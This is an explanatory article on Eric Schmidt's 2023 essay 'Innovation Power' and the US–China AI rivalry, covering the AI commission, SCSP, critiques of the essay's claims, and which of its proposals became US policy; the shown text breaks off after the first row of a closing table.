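# Eric Schmidt's "Innovation Power": the 2023 essay on AI and the US–China rivalry

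## From Google to the AI commission and SCSP, 2016–2022

*Innovation Power* is an essay by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, in the March/April 2023 issue of the US journal *Foreign Affairs*. Schmidt argued that innovation power, his term for a country's ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technologies, will decide the rivalry between the United States and China. He considered artificial intelligence (AI) central to that ability and asked the US government to fund and organise the effort to strengthen it. The essay draws on two ideas common in American debate about AI. Great-power competition is rivalry between the strongest states for military, economic and political influence, and race framing is the description of AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win.

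By 2023, Schmidt had spent seven years advising the US government on technology, and most of the essay's proposals had already appeared in reports by two bodies he chaired. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the AI commission), and Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private non-profit, to continue the commission's work.

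### Google, the Pentagon and China's 2017 plan

Schmidt joined Google in 2001, ran it until 2011 and stayed on as executive chairman and later technical adviser. In 2016 he became founding chair of the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the US secretary of defense, and he led it until 2020. The board pressed the Pentagon to modernise its software and copy commercial practice, according to the magazine AI Today (2025). In 2018 Mac Thornberry, then chair of the House Armed Services Committee, asked Schmidt to join the new AI commission. Congress had set up the commission through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly defence law that it also uses to pass many other measures.

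Between the two appointments, AI became a national priority in China. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen in May 2017. Schmidt attended both matches. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

American defence circles worried about the money and organisation behind the plan as much as the date. Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, later wrote in *America Could Lose the Tech Contest With China* (2022) that the Chinese strategy had generated billions in new funding and chosen national champions. It had also tied AI to military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of moving technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. The United States had no similar strategy, and NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition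 and Cooperation*, a chapter of the commission's final report, described US policy as a collection of disparate activities with few resources. Total federal spending on research and development had fallen from a peak above 2% of GDP to 0.7% by 2018.

### The commission's final report

The commission had 15 members, among them Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The commission delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021, along with draft laws and executive orders so that Congress and the president could act quickly.

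Schmidt and Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if current trends continued, and that the US armed forces could lose their technical edge in the same period unless they adopted AI faster.

The commission was warning about the trend, and granted that the leading indexes still placed the United States ahead. In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, a 2022 article for the journal *Daedalus*, Schmidt cited an index that also put the United States ahead, scoring it five times higher than China on AI talent. The roughly ten countries in the tier below the two leaders were all US allies or partners. The case for urgency therefore rested on how fast the gap was closing, which is harder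 to measure than its size.

The remedies came with sums and dates:

| Recommendation | Sum or target | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Federal non-defence AI research | $32 billion a year, from about $1 billion in fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2026 |
| A new National Technology Foundation | $20 billion a year | Fiscal 2026 |
| All federally funded research and development | At least 1% of GDP | About five years |
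| National AI Research Institutes | 30 more, for $600 million | Funded over fiscal 2022–2024 |
| Pentagon AI research | $8 billion a year, from about $1.5 billion | 2025 |
| Chip manufacturing in the United States | Perhaps $35 billion in investment and incentives | No date |
| Armed forces and intelligence agencies | "AI-ready" | 2025 |

The civilian research figures come from NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the detailed plan for that part of the report. The chip figure comes from the chairs' letter, and the Pentagon figures come from Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). The rows overlap because some of the AI research money would have gone through the new foundation, an agency meant to move inventions from the laboratory towards the market.

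The commission's largest request was for Congress to double non-defence AI research funding every year, from a baseline of $1 billion to $32 billion in 2026. That takes five doublings, so the first would have to fall in fiscal 2022. About half of the total increase would come in the last year, when funding would rise from $16 billion to $32 billion. The commission argued that this much money was needed because universities were losing professors and graduate students to industry, and the supply of trained people was falling behind what companies and agencies needed.

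In their letter, Schmidt and Work wrote of $40 billion for AI research. They did not break the figure down, but it equals the $32 billion civilian target plus the Pentagon's $8 billion. They called it a down payment and expected "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years". To answer objections to industrial policy (government support for chosen industries), they noted that President Eisenhower, a fiscal conservative, worked with a Democratic Congress in 1956 to commit $10 billion ($96 billion in 2021 money) to the interstate highways. The precedent is a fair reply to the charge that such spending is un-American. It is weaker as evidence that AI research would repay the money, because a government can forecast road traffic far better than research results.

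Besides funding, the commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president and run day to day by a new presidential assistant. The council would write a national technology strategy and oversee its execution. The commission thought that none of the White House's existing councils for security, economics and science was responsible for technology policy as a whole, which left the president and vice president to reconcile the councils' competing positions. The commissioners said they wanted a better balance between government, industry and universities, and denied wanting a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

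They called the shortage of digital experts the greatest obstacle to making the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies AI-ready by 2025. They proposed a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve corps of outside experts, and a digital corps, modelled on the Army Medical Corps, to organise the technologists already in government. They also wanted a second National Defense Education Act to fund thousands of fellowships, and they wanted to make visas and green cards easier for skilled immigrants to get.

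The report proposed narrow export controls aimed at the machines that make advanced chips. The commission thought that controls on AI algorithms would fail because the algorithms were already so widely available, and that sweeping controls on general-use chips would damage the American chip industry. None of the largest makers of chipmaking machines was in China, yet China accounted for 29% of world imports of them between 2014 and 2018. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a policy of "presumptive denial", under which they would refuse by default to license exports to China of extreme ultraviolet and argon fluoride immersion lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Without these machines China would struggle to build the most advanced plants, and without spare parts it would struggle to keep somewhat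 older ones running. The goal was to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

The commission proposed much lighter controls on high-end AI chips themselves. American sellers would certify that buyers would not use the chips to violate human rights, and would report sales to China. In its summary of the same chapter, the commission ranked all such controls below research, entrepreneurship and talent.

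The commission also wanted a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology, and "targeted disentanglement" in sensitive sectors rather than a general break. It rejected a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons as unfeasible and against US interests. But it wanted Washington to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

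### A private successor

The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt launched its successor, SCSP, on 5 October, as announced in SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Miller's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (2021) reported that the team behind the final report would carry on with Schmidt's backing. The commission's senior staff mostly took similar posts at SCSP, whose staff list has Bajraktari as chief executive, the commission's chief of staff as chief operating officer, its director of operations as chief of staff and its general counsel as legal director. Work joined the board, as did Thornberry, who had recruited Schmidt to the commission.

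The funding was now private. According to its launch notice, SCSP was a private foundation and a subsidiary of the Schmidt Innovation Fund, another private foundation. SCSP's reports agree with the 2023 essay, but they are not independent support for it because Schmidt founded and chaired the organisation.

SCSP modeled itself on the Special Studies Project of the 1950s. Nelson Rockefeller had brought together people from business, universities and government, with Henry Kissinger as director, to work out how the United States should respond to the Soviet Union and rapid technical change. The project's papers became the book *Prospect for America*. Kissinger, who had just written a book on AI with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, drew the parallel himself in the opening letter to SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022). SCSP adopted the older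 project's aim of building a "working consensus" outside government that elected leaders of either party could use.

That report, published on 12 September 2022, widened the commission's subject from AI to a group of technologies that included biotechnology, new energy sources and advanced manufacturing. It named 2025 to 2030 as the critical years. Its introduction describes an American defeat: China captures trillions of dollars from the next wave of technology, countries that depend on Chinese networks gradually come under Beijing's influence, the US military's advantage erodes and China annexes Taiwan. The scenario shows what Schmidt and his colleagues feared, but SCSP offered it as a way to understand the stakes and attached no probabilities to it.

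*Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, the first chapter of SCSP's report, argued that the United States had almost missed the importance of advanced chips, 5G mobile networks and AI because no one in government had the job of spotting such technologies and planning for them. After 1945, government, industry and universities had driven American innovation together. Since then, venture capital had become an independent force, online crowds had begun to fund and carry out research, and the government had lost some of its power to set direction. SCSP wanted a national process to identify important technologies, write an action plan for each and raise public and private money to carry it out.

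The same chapter discusses diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy, as distinct from its invention. SCSP, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argued that leadership belongs to countries that can "scale, deploy, and commercialize" new technologies. It covered manufacturing in a separate chapter on the economy and more fully in a paper that followed in November, *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage* (2022). SCSP argued that companies had moved so much production to East Asia that the United States, though strong in software, was vulnerable in hardware.

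### What the essay inherited

Schmidt's own articles from 2022 cover much of the same material, with changing emphasis. The *Daedalus* article, which he wrote before Russia invaded Ukraine that February, is the most cautious. Schmidt worried most in it about network platforms, digital services that become more valuable as more people use them. If Chinese firms owned the dominant ones, he argued, Beijing could collect foreign users' data and threaten to withdraw services that other countries depended on. He said private companies had been America's great strength but could not match China's resources alone, so he called for a "hybrid approach" aligning them more closely with government. He also spent several pages on the danger that AI would speed up wars and unsettle nuclear deterrence, and urged rivals to explore limits on military AI while competing. He admitted that such limits would be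 hard to verify, since anyone can copy a trained system and run it on fairly small machines.

Schmidt and Bajraktari took a sharper tone in September in *America Could Lose the Tech Contest With China*, accusing Washington of always reacting late. It had acted on 5G after the Chinese company Huawei entered allied networks, and on chips after a two-year supply crisis. They noted that the Pentagon relied on East Asian suppliers for 98% of the commercial chips it used. They wanted a White House-led plan for the next technologies, closer work with allies on export controls and research, and armed forces with better software and cheap, easily made AI-enabled platforms. They did not mention limits on military AI, which had been prominent in *Daedalus*. In December, Schmidt drew on the events of 2022 in *The Global Struggle for Tech Mastery*, an article for Project Syndicate, to argue that democracies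 must design, build and govern the technology platforms of the future.

Most of the 2023 essay's main ideas therefore predated it: technology as the core of the rivalry, a larger role for government that stops short of state direction, public money for research and chips, skilled immigration, and faster military adoption. So did the claim that a lead in AI reinforces itself. The commission had said in 2021 that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", though the executive summary containing that line offered no evidence for it. The commission's claim is more modest than a claim of decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.

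The 2023 essay introduced the term "innovation power" to cover both invention and diffusion. It also opened with Ukraine's defence as evidence of what technology does for a weaker army, and it discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Schmidt defined as AI able to do any mental task a human can. Neither the *Daedalus* article nor the September one, both from 2022, used the Ukraine example or mentioned AGI. The commission's research plan had listed "more general AI" last among eleven priorities, as a scientific problem for the government to fund, but in 2023 Schmidt made it part of the contest with China.

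## The essay's argument and how its steps hold up, 2023

Schmidt opened the essay with the Russian advance on Kyiv in February 2022. Russia had more than twice as many soldiers as Ukraine and over ten times the military budget, and US intelligence agencies expected the capital to fall within two weeks. Schmidt argued that Ukraine held out partly because it was quicker to use technology. The government moved its critical data to the cloud, citizens reported Russian units through a government phone app, and SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept the country connected. He also credited Ukrainian resolve, Russian weakness and Western support, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

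### From Ukraine to AGI

Schmidt used the example to introduce innovation power, which he thought strengthened a country in three ways. Better weapons help it win and deter wars. Control of important technologies gives it economic leverage over its customers. Huawei's components made up around 70% of Africa's 4G networks, and Schmidt thought this made African governments reluctant to criticise China. Streaming services and famous universities make a country attractive to foreigners.

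In a 2023 interview published by the Australian think tank ASPI, Schmidt went further than the essay. He told Michael Pezzullo, a senior Australian official, that innovation would drive the future rather than hard or soft power. The essay's claim is easier to defend, since a country still needs armies and markets to turn an invention into influence.

Schmidt described innovation as a loop. A country invents something, adopts it widely and adapts it in use, then applies what it has learned to the next invention. For example, American 4G networks made apps such as Uber practical. Uber refined its service at home, took it abroad and learned from its new customers. Schmidt argued that if any step in the loop fails, the country can no longer innovate well.

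He then claimed that AI changes how long a lead can last. With bronze, steel, steam power and nuclear fission, a rival caught up with the leader once it crossed a threshold of mastery. In his view, AI has no such threshold because it helps scientists make further discoveries, including discoveries about AI. Faster computers likewise help engineers build faster computers, which was not true of aircraft.

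AGI is the extreme case. Schmidt thought it was years or perhaps decades away, but expected that the first country to build it would gain a massive advantage, because that country could use AGI to develop better AGI and pull ahead in every other science. He compared the result to the short period of American nuclear superiority in the late 1940s.

The essay also compares how the two countries support innovation. The Chinese government lets companies compete at home, then funds the winners as national champions that serve both commerce and the state. The US government pays for basic science and leaves most of the rest to a scattered set of private firms. Schmidt judged that the United States was still ahead overall but that China led in some fields, such as AI surveillance. He thought advances over the next five to ten years (to between 2028 and 2033) would decide which country prevailed.

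### What Schmidt asked of the state

Most of the essay's proposals repeat those of the AI commission and SCSP: more federal money for research and for turning it into products, a White House technology council, support for chip manufacturing, and easier immigration for skilled people. Schmidt also wanted more radio spectrum for wireless networks. He left private companies and investors to build and sell the products, but complained that venture capital, though good at commercialising inventions, did little for harder scientific problems that take longer to pay off.

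Schmidt was blunter about immigration in the interview than in the essay. He told ASPI's audience that the United States trained foreign students in quantum science and then expelled them, so they went home and built China's quantum programme.

Schmidt asked for faster military procurement and a strategy that SCSP called Offset-X. An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an opponent's advantage in numbers, as the United States did against Soviet ground forces during the Cold War. Offset-X relies on networks of cheap, partly autonomous machines under human control. Schmidt said in the interview that armies had one drone for every 2,000 soldiers, and that as a soldier he would want 50 in front of him and 50 behind. He proposed testing alternatives against each other, such as a crewed fighter against a drone, to get past officials and contractors who favour existing designs.

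In the essay's best-known cost example, two Ukrainian missiles costing about $500,000 each sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in the Black Sea in April 2022. Schmidt valued the ship at $750 million, about 750 times the cost of the missiles.

That figure covers only the two missiles that hit, not the launchers, the radar, the trained crews, the intelligence that located the ship or the years spent designing the missile. If those had cost $50 million and Ukraine had used them for nothing else, the ratio would fall to about 15 to 1. Missiles that miss also cost money, and one spectacular success is weak evidence about the average attack. A missile also cannot do a cruiser's job, which includes defending other ships from aircraft.

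Even at 15 to 1 the exchange favours the attacker, so the example shows that large ships are vulnerable to cheap weapons, but not that a navy could save nearly that much by replacing its ships with missiles. The same caution applies to a figure Schmidt gave at Harvard that autumn. Cunningham (2023), in *Eric Schmidt on Benefits, Challenges of AI*, reported him saying that a $6,000 drone could destroy two tanks worth $5 million each.

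### Had technology transformed the war in Ukraine?

Stephen Biddle, a Columbia University professor who studies military methods, argued in 2023 that new technology had not revolutionized warfare in Ukraine. He made the case in *Foreign Affairs* and in a shorter Military Times article, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). In the shorter article, he responds to people who think the war is transforming warfare and does not name Schmidt or his essay.

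Biddle compared tank losses in Ukraine with those in earlier wars, when few people had concluded from heavy losses that tanks were obsolete. Many observers drew that conclusion in Ukraine, where each side had lost more than half of its original tanks in a year and a half. Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943 and 122% in 1944, and Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918.

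Biddle made a similar calculation for artillery, which by some estimates was causing 80–90% of Ukrainian casualties. Assuming that artillery also caused 85% of Russian casualties, and using Ukraine's estimate of total Russian casualties, he found that Ukrainian guns, helped by drones, inflicted about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this rise as the continuation of a slow trend.

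Biddle's explanation was that armies adapt. Russia jammed the satellite signals that guided American HIMARS rockets, and both sides spread out, dug in and hid. The Saltzman Institute's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs* summarises a later essay in which he attributed the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive to an entirely orthodox Russian defence in depth.

The artillery comparison is the stronger of the two. If Ukraine overstated Russian casualties, the true rate was below eight and even closer to the historical trend. The tank percentages are harder to interpret because they reflect wartime production as well as vulnerability. An army can lose more than 100% of its tanks in a year only if factories keep replacing them.

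The best reply came from the former Ukrainian defence minister Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026). *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* argued that a military revolution occurs when new technology makes established doctrines unreliable, even if older weapons remain in use. By his figures, drone units made up 20% of Ukraine's forces and caused more than 80% of enemy casualties, and Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025. Precision used to be expensive, so Western armies bought small numbers of accurate weapons. Ukraine and Russia now have large numbers of them, and control of the upper air no longer protects troops from drones flying just above them.

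Drones have thus displaced artillery as the main cause of casualties since Biddle wrote, so his casualty figures for 2023 no longer describe the war. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, another former Ukrainian defence minister, gave an even higher share, though he was counting strikes and not casualties.

His broader point has held up better, because the front has moved little. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) gave up their earlier view that drones were leading a military revolution. They argued that drones are so effective in Ukraine because Russia cannot coordinate infantry, armour and aircraft, which leaves its troops in fixed positions where operators can find them. An army that could move quickly, they argued, would overrun the operators and their launch sites. Nobody has tested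 this in a large war between well-trained mobile forces. Zagorodnyuk would answer that drones are one reason armies can no longer manoeuvre.

Schmidt's opening claim that technology helped a weaker country survive does not depend on a revolution in warfare. In the ASPI interview, he himself described the front as a "World War I–type battle". Biddle's argument is a stronger objection to the essay's forecast that autonomous drones will eventually replace soldiers and crewed artillery altogether. Evidence from three more years of war gives Schmidt more support on the importance of drones, but Ukraine has continued to need infantry and guns.

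### Invention or diffusion?

Jeffrey Ding, whom SCSP had cited on diffusion, offers a different account of how technology changes the balance between great powers. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most parts of an economy. Ding argues that the country that adopts such a technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it. In his view, the most important factor is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can put the technology to work, along with the schools and institutions that train them.

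Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews, go through his historical cases:

| Period | Common explanation | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain led in textiles and steam engines | Britain had many mechanical engineers, and trade associations linked them to scientists and entrepreneurs |
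| Second Industrial Revolution | Dominance of new industries brings power, as with German chemicals | The United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries |
| Late 20th century | Japan's lead in electronics should have carried it past the United States | Computers spread faster and more widely through the US economy |

Japan matters most to the argument because the common explanation predicted a change of leadership that did not happen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From laboratory to hegemony* attributes this to America's broad base of software engineers and computer scientists. Ding adds a statistical chapter on software skills and the spread of computers in a larger group of countries.

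Schmidt's definition of innovation power includes adoption and adaptation, and his Uber example is about diffusion. He also praised Chinese companies for adopting and commercialising foreign breakthroughs. Ding's work therefore supports two of the definition's three parts, but it conflicts with the essay on three other points.

Ding's work challenges Schmidt's claim that AI differs from all earlier technologies. Schmidt listed steam power among those with a single threshold, whereas Ding treats it as a general-purpose technology that went on producing improvements and new uses for decades. If Ding is right, countries have faced technologies like AI before, and history is a better guide than Schmidt allowed. They also disagree about timing. Ding expects a long delay between the arrival of a general-purpose technology and the productivity growth that follows, so a contest over AI would probably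 not end within five to ten years. They also differ over who is likely to win, as Ding thinks the United States is better placed to train people to use AI across its economy. Drezner contrasts this with the views of "the Graham Allisons and Eric Schmidts of the world", but he cites a 2020 paper by the two men, not the 2023 essay.

Among Ding's reviewers, Drezner complains that the theory identifies general-purpose technologies only in hindsight and has little to offer a government choosing what to fund now. He also says Ding leaves out politics, although diffusion creates losers who may resist it. Wei and Solingen note that governments sometimes deliberately block a technology, and that a country may depend on foreign suppliers for the technology it wants to spread. David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, which would make the Japanese case weaker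 evidence for the diffusion theory.

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be an exception because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. If AI systems could do the work of the engineers in Ding's theory, a shortage of trained people would hold a country back much less. Schmidt's argument that AI is different similarly depends on AI being able to do the work of the researchers who improve it.

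### Does AI speed up AI research?

The essay's claim that AI speeds up innovation was mostly a prediction in 2023. By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial share of the work in the leading laboratories, but it was still unclear whether this had made progress faster overall.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, has the most direct figures, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents.

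Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the rise may not reflect ability alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quoted the company as saying "humans are still central to AI development".

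Uneven performance limits the gain, because the steps that still need people slow the whole process. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. That would be a large gain, but far from the runaway process that Schmidt imagined for AGI.

A second kind of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and that after February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data, and the test text came from OpenAI's own code.

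METR also tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these skills are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Neither trend shows what caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, proposed a more ordinary explanation for the fall in loss: OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and released two years of accumulated human research at once, with spare computing power to exploit it. gw did not claim to have proved this, but thought any other explanation had to do better.

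In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, another LessWrong writer made a similar argument about scores on capability tests. The writer observed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both changes could have come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, which Anthropic may have adopted at scale after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because the agents of that time were too weak. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise places a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that progress on this test may have stayed steady because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those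 conditions.

The measures also give conflicting results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in December. He pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broader capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain the mismatch, METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

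Schmidt was right that AI would help build AI, and this happened earlier than many people expected. The evidence for a self-reinforcing speed-up is weaker, because human research, more computing power and new training methods could account for much of the recent progress.

### Leads that grow and rivals that catch up

Even a strong feedback loop would not guarantee a lasting national lead. Schmidt argued that innovation produces more innovation, which should help the leading country. He also wrote that open research and open-source software now spread technology faster, so rivals catch up at record speed, as China did in 4G. He did not say which effect was stronger.

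Suppose the leader's technology stands at 100 and the follower's at 90, and each improves by 30% a year on its own. The follower also closes 20% of the original gap by copying. After a year the leader is at 130 and the follower at 119. The gap has grown from 10 points to 11, but it has shrunk from 10% of the leader's level to about 8.5%. The leader can widen its proportional lead only if its growth rate rises as its technology improves, by enough to outweigh the copying. Schmidt assumes such growth in his account of AGI and describes the copying in his account of 4G.

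The war in Ukraine gives more support to the claim that rivals can copy innovations. Zagorodnyuk describes Ukraine as ahead in some areas and Russia in others, with each side constantly introducing new weapons and countermeasures. Iran pioneered the long-range Shahed drone, and Russia now makes such drones in large numbers and has launched almost a thousand in a single night. The comparison with AI is limited, because these drones are much easier to copy than a frontier AI system, which also needs scarce chips.

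Schmidt seemed to move towards the view that a lead in AI would not last long. Earlier in 2023 he had used the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to illustrate what the first country to reach AGI might gain. At Harvard that November, according to Cunningham, he contrasted AI with that monopoly and said the advantage in AI would change hands rapidly.

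## What US governments adopted, 2021–2026

The two policies closest to the essay's argument came before its publication in February 2023, so it cannot have caused either. In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories and sets higher targets for research spending. Two months later his administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *China Goes on the Offensive in the Chip War* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the two as parts of one plan to build up American chipmaking and deny China the best processors. Any influence Schmidt had on these policies came through the commission, SCSP and the people who had worked there.

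### How the commission's proposals became law

Schmidt explained the commission's method in 2023, at an event that SCSP ran with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. In FDD's transcript, *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, he says a friend who had studied commissions for a doctorate told him that most of them fail, with people admiring the report and then nothing happening. The commission's staff therefore drafted legislation for Congress to pass through the NDAA. Schmidt called this "pretty arrogant on our part" and estimated that about two-thirds of the drafts had made it into the act. Northrop (2022), in *The Bridge Builder*, a profile for the magazine The Wire China, reported that 54 provisions written by the commission had become law.

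Such counts measure text, so they give a clause ordering a study the same weight as one funding a programme. The commission had much less success with its largest request. Its schedule called for about $4 billion of civilian AI research in fiscal 2023, but Schmidt told Congress that May that the figure was still $2 billion.

The method also relied on commission staff moving into government. Schmidt said at the FDD event that these staff "are your emissaries", and compared this to business, where a company is more likely to buy from you if one of your own people works there. He had just met senior State Department officials to discuss AI, and one of them, Seth Center, had worked with him on the commission.

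Other commissions did the same. Mark Montgomery, who ran the Cyberspace Solarium Commission on cyber security, said at the event that 23 of its roughly 25 long-serving staff had gone into government. Its co-chair, Representative Mike Gallagher, said it had copied Schmidt's commission in drafting bills.

Northrop wrote in June 2022 that the commission's report had heavily influenced the China competition bill, which became the CHIPS and Science Act that summer. But parts of the bill predated the report. Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young proposed a large technology arm for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in May 2020. Congress authorised chip subsidies, without yet funding them, in an NDAA that became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. The commission had already sent Congress interim recommendations, so it may have helped, but the chip industry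 and members of both parties were also pushing for these measures.

### Where the chip controls came from

The administration revealed its chip controls in stages, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the think tank CSIS. Restrictions disclosed on 1 September 2022 stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, and the full policy followed on 7 October. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a law-journal article, reports that the rule covered the most advanced American chips, the software for designing them, and the machines for making them, including their components. It also applied to foreign manufacturers that use American technology. Because every high-end chip has some link to the United States, China had no equivalent supplier to turn to.

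The controls on machines resembled what Schmidt's commission had recommended, but those on chips were much stricter than the certificates and sales reports it had proposed. The administration also wanted a bigger lead than the commission's two generations. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible", according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. He was speaking at SCSP's own technology summit, which shows how close Schmidt's organisation was to the White House.

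*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, uses WIRED's reporting to name the officials who did the key work. Several had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Jason Matheny is the one with a direct link to Schmidt. He founded CSET, sat on the AI commission and advised the White House on technology and national security in 2021 and 2022. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan came to the White House from CSET, as did Saif Khan, who had studied the chip supply chain there.

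CSET's main backer was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which also supported the think tank RAND. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's primary funder too, as the article discloses. The article's account of the foundation's influence is more believable because Transformer had little reason to exaggerate that influence.

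The idea of using chipmaking machinery as a chokepoint also predated the commission's report. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to stop the manufacturer ASML from shipping its most advanced lithography machines to China. The controls thus had several sources, including Schmidt's circle.

The political scientist Henry Farrell gives Schmidt far more credit. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a 2025 article in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he sees an excellent case for calling Schmidt the most influential American foreign policy thinker of the early 21st century. Farrell argues that the old "Washington Consensus", the free-market rules that guided the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, has given way to a "New Washington Consensus", which Schmidt did more than anyone else to shape. He reduces it to four claims:

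- Competition between the United States and China matters above everything else.
- AGI is close.
- Whoever builds AGI first will probably win.
- America's great advantage is its hold over the chips needed to train powerful AI.

Farrell bases his assessment on Schmidt's talks and leadership of the commission, and does not mention the 2023 essay. The first and third claims match the essay well, but the second does not, because Schmidt was much less sure in 2023 that AGI was close. On the fourth, the sweeping version of the chip policy came from Sullivan and his colleagues.

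Farrell says he based his view that officials cared so much about AGI on informal conversations in Washington. He also cites interviews by the researcher Graham Webster, in which former Biden officials confirmed that some of them had expected AI to reach a turning point that could give one country a large military and economic lead. The interviews support Farrell's description of what officials believed, but they are weaker evidence that the belief came from Schmidt, and Farrell says CSET also played an important part.

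### The essay reaches Congress

On 8 March 2023, Schmidt testified about AI to a House oversight subcommittee and submitted the essay along with three other documents: the commission's final report, SCSP's 2022 report, and a newspaper article he had written with Kissinger and Huttenlocher. *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (Schmidt 2023) discusses generative AI at length but covers China only briefly. It includes a sample statement that he had asked ChatGPT to write in his voice.

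His appearance on 17 May was closer to the essay. Gallagher had invited him to a hearing on China's economic policies held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Gallagher chaired. In the committee's transcript, *Leveling the Playing Field* (2023), Schmidt defined innovation power more simply than he had in print: "the way you win is you innovate ahead of the competition". He credited the American lead in AI to "remarkably good decisions" by the Trump and Biden administrations on hardware exports. He repeated several of the commission's requests and told members to pass technology legislation every year, because one successful law would not settle a continuing contest.

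Gallagher told the audience that copies of the essay were available at the back of the room. At the FDD event a few weeks later, he commended the testimony and the article.

The essay had readers in Congress, including Gallagher, who chaired the committee most concerned with China. He praised it but did not credit it with any bill. For allies, the essay summarized a programme they already knew.

### What became of the requests

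| What Schmidt asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| More federal research money | The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $15.6 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2024 and $17.8 billion in fiscal 2026. Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion and $8.75 billion. |
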